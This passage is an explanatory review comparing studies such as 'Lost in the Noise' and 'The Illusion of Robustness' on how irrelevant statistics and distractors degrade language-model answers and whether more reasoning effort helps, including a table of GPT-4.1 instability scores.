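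The method came from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which reports cases where more reasoning lowers accuracy. One of its tests adds irrelevant statistics to very simple problems. A problem might begin "You have a cat and a dog" and then give the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. In *Lost in the Noise*, a Qwen3 model given problems of this kind attended much more to the irrelevant material when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

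Comparing several answers to the same question is a good way to rule out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model may write more because it is already confused, and stopping it early wouldn't necessarily give a better answer.

*The Illusion of Robustness* changed the amount of reasoning directly, and its results were more favourable. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low greatly reduced both its instability and the fall on its worst-hit questions. GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning, improved when the prompt asked it to reason step by step:

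| GPT-4.1 | Instability | Fall on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, step by step | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| SimpleQA, no reasoning | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| SimpleQA, step by step | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Reasoning may have helped less on SimpleQA because its questions test recall of facts. A model that hasn't learned who directed a film usually can't work it out.

More reasoning didn't always make models more stable. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce the fall on the worst-hit questions for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that noise had caused before, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Meaningful distractors are meant to cause this kind of error, so reasoning may protect a model less against distractors than against noise.

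Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. *The Illusion of Robustness* cites *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) for the finding that long irrelevant context can shorten a model's reasoning and make its answers worse. Its own measurements partly support this. At high effort, noise cut the average reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4's reasoning grew slightly, from 486 tokens to 536.

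In *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, models reasoned for longer as the added text became more similar to the question. The two results are compatible if models reason longer to check text that looks relevant but reason less when the prompt is full of text that looks irrelevant.

The two studies therefore don't settle whether reasoning helps against distractors. *Lost in the Noise* used distractors but only observed answer length, without controlling reasoning effort. *The Illusion of Robustness* controlled reasoning effort but used noise instead of distractors. Running the same questions with hard negatives at several levels of effort would separate the effects of reasoning and confusion.
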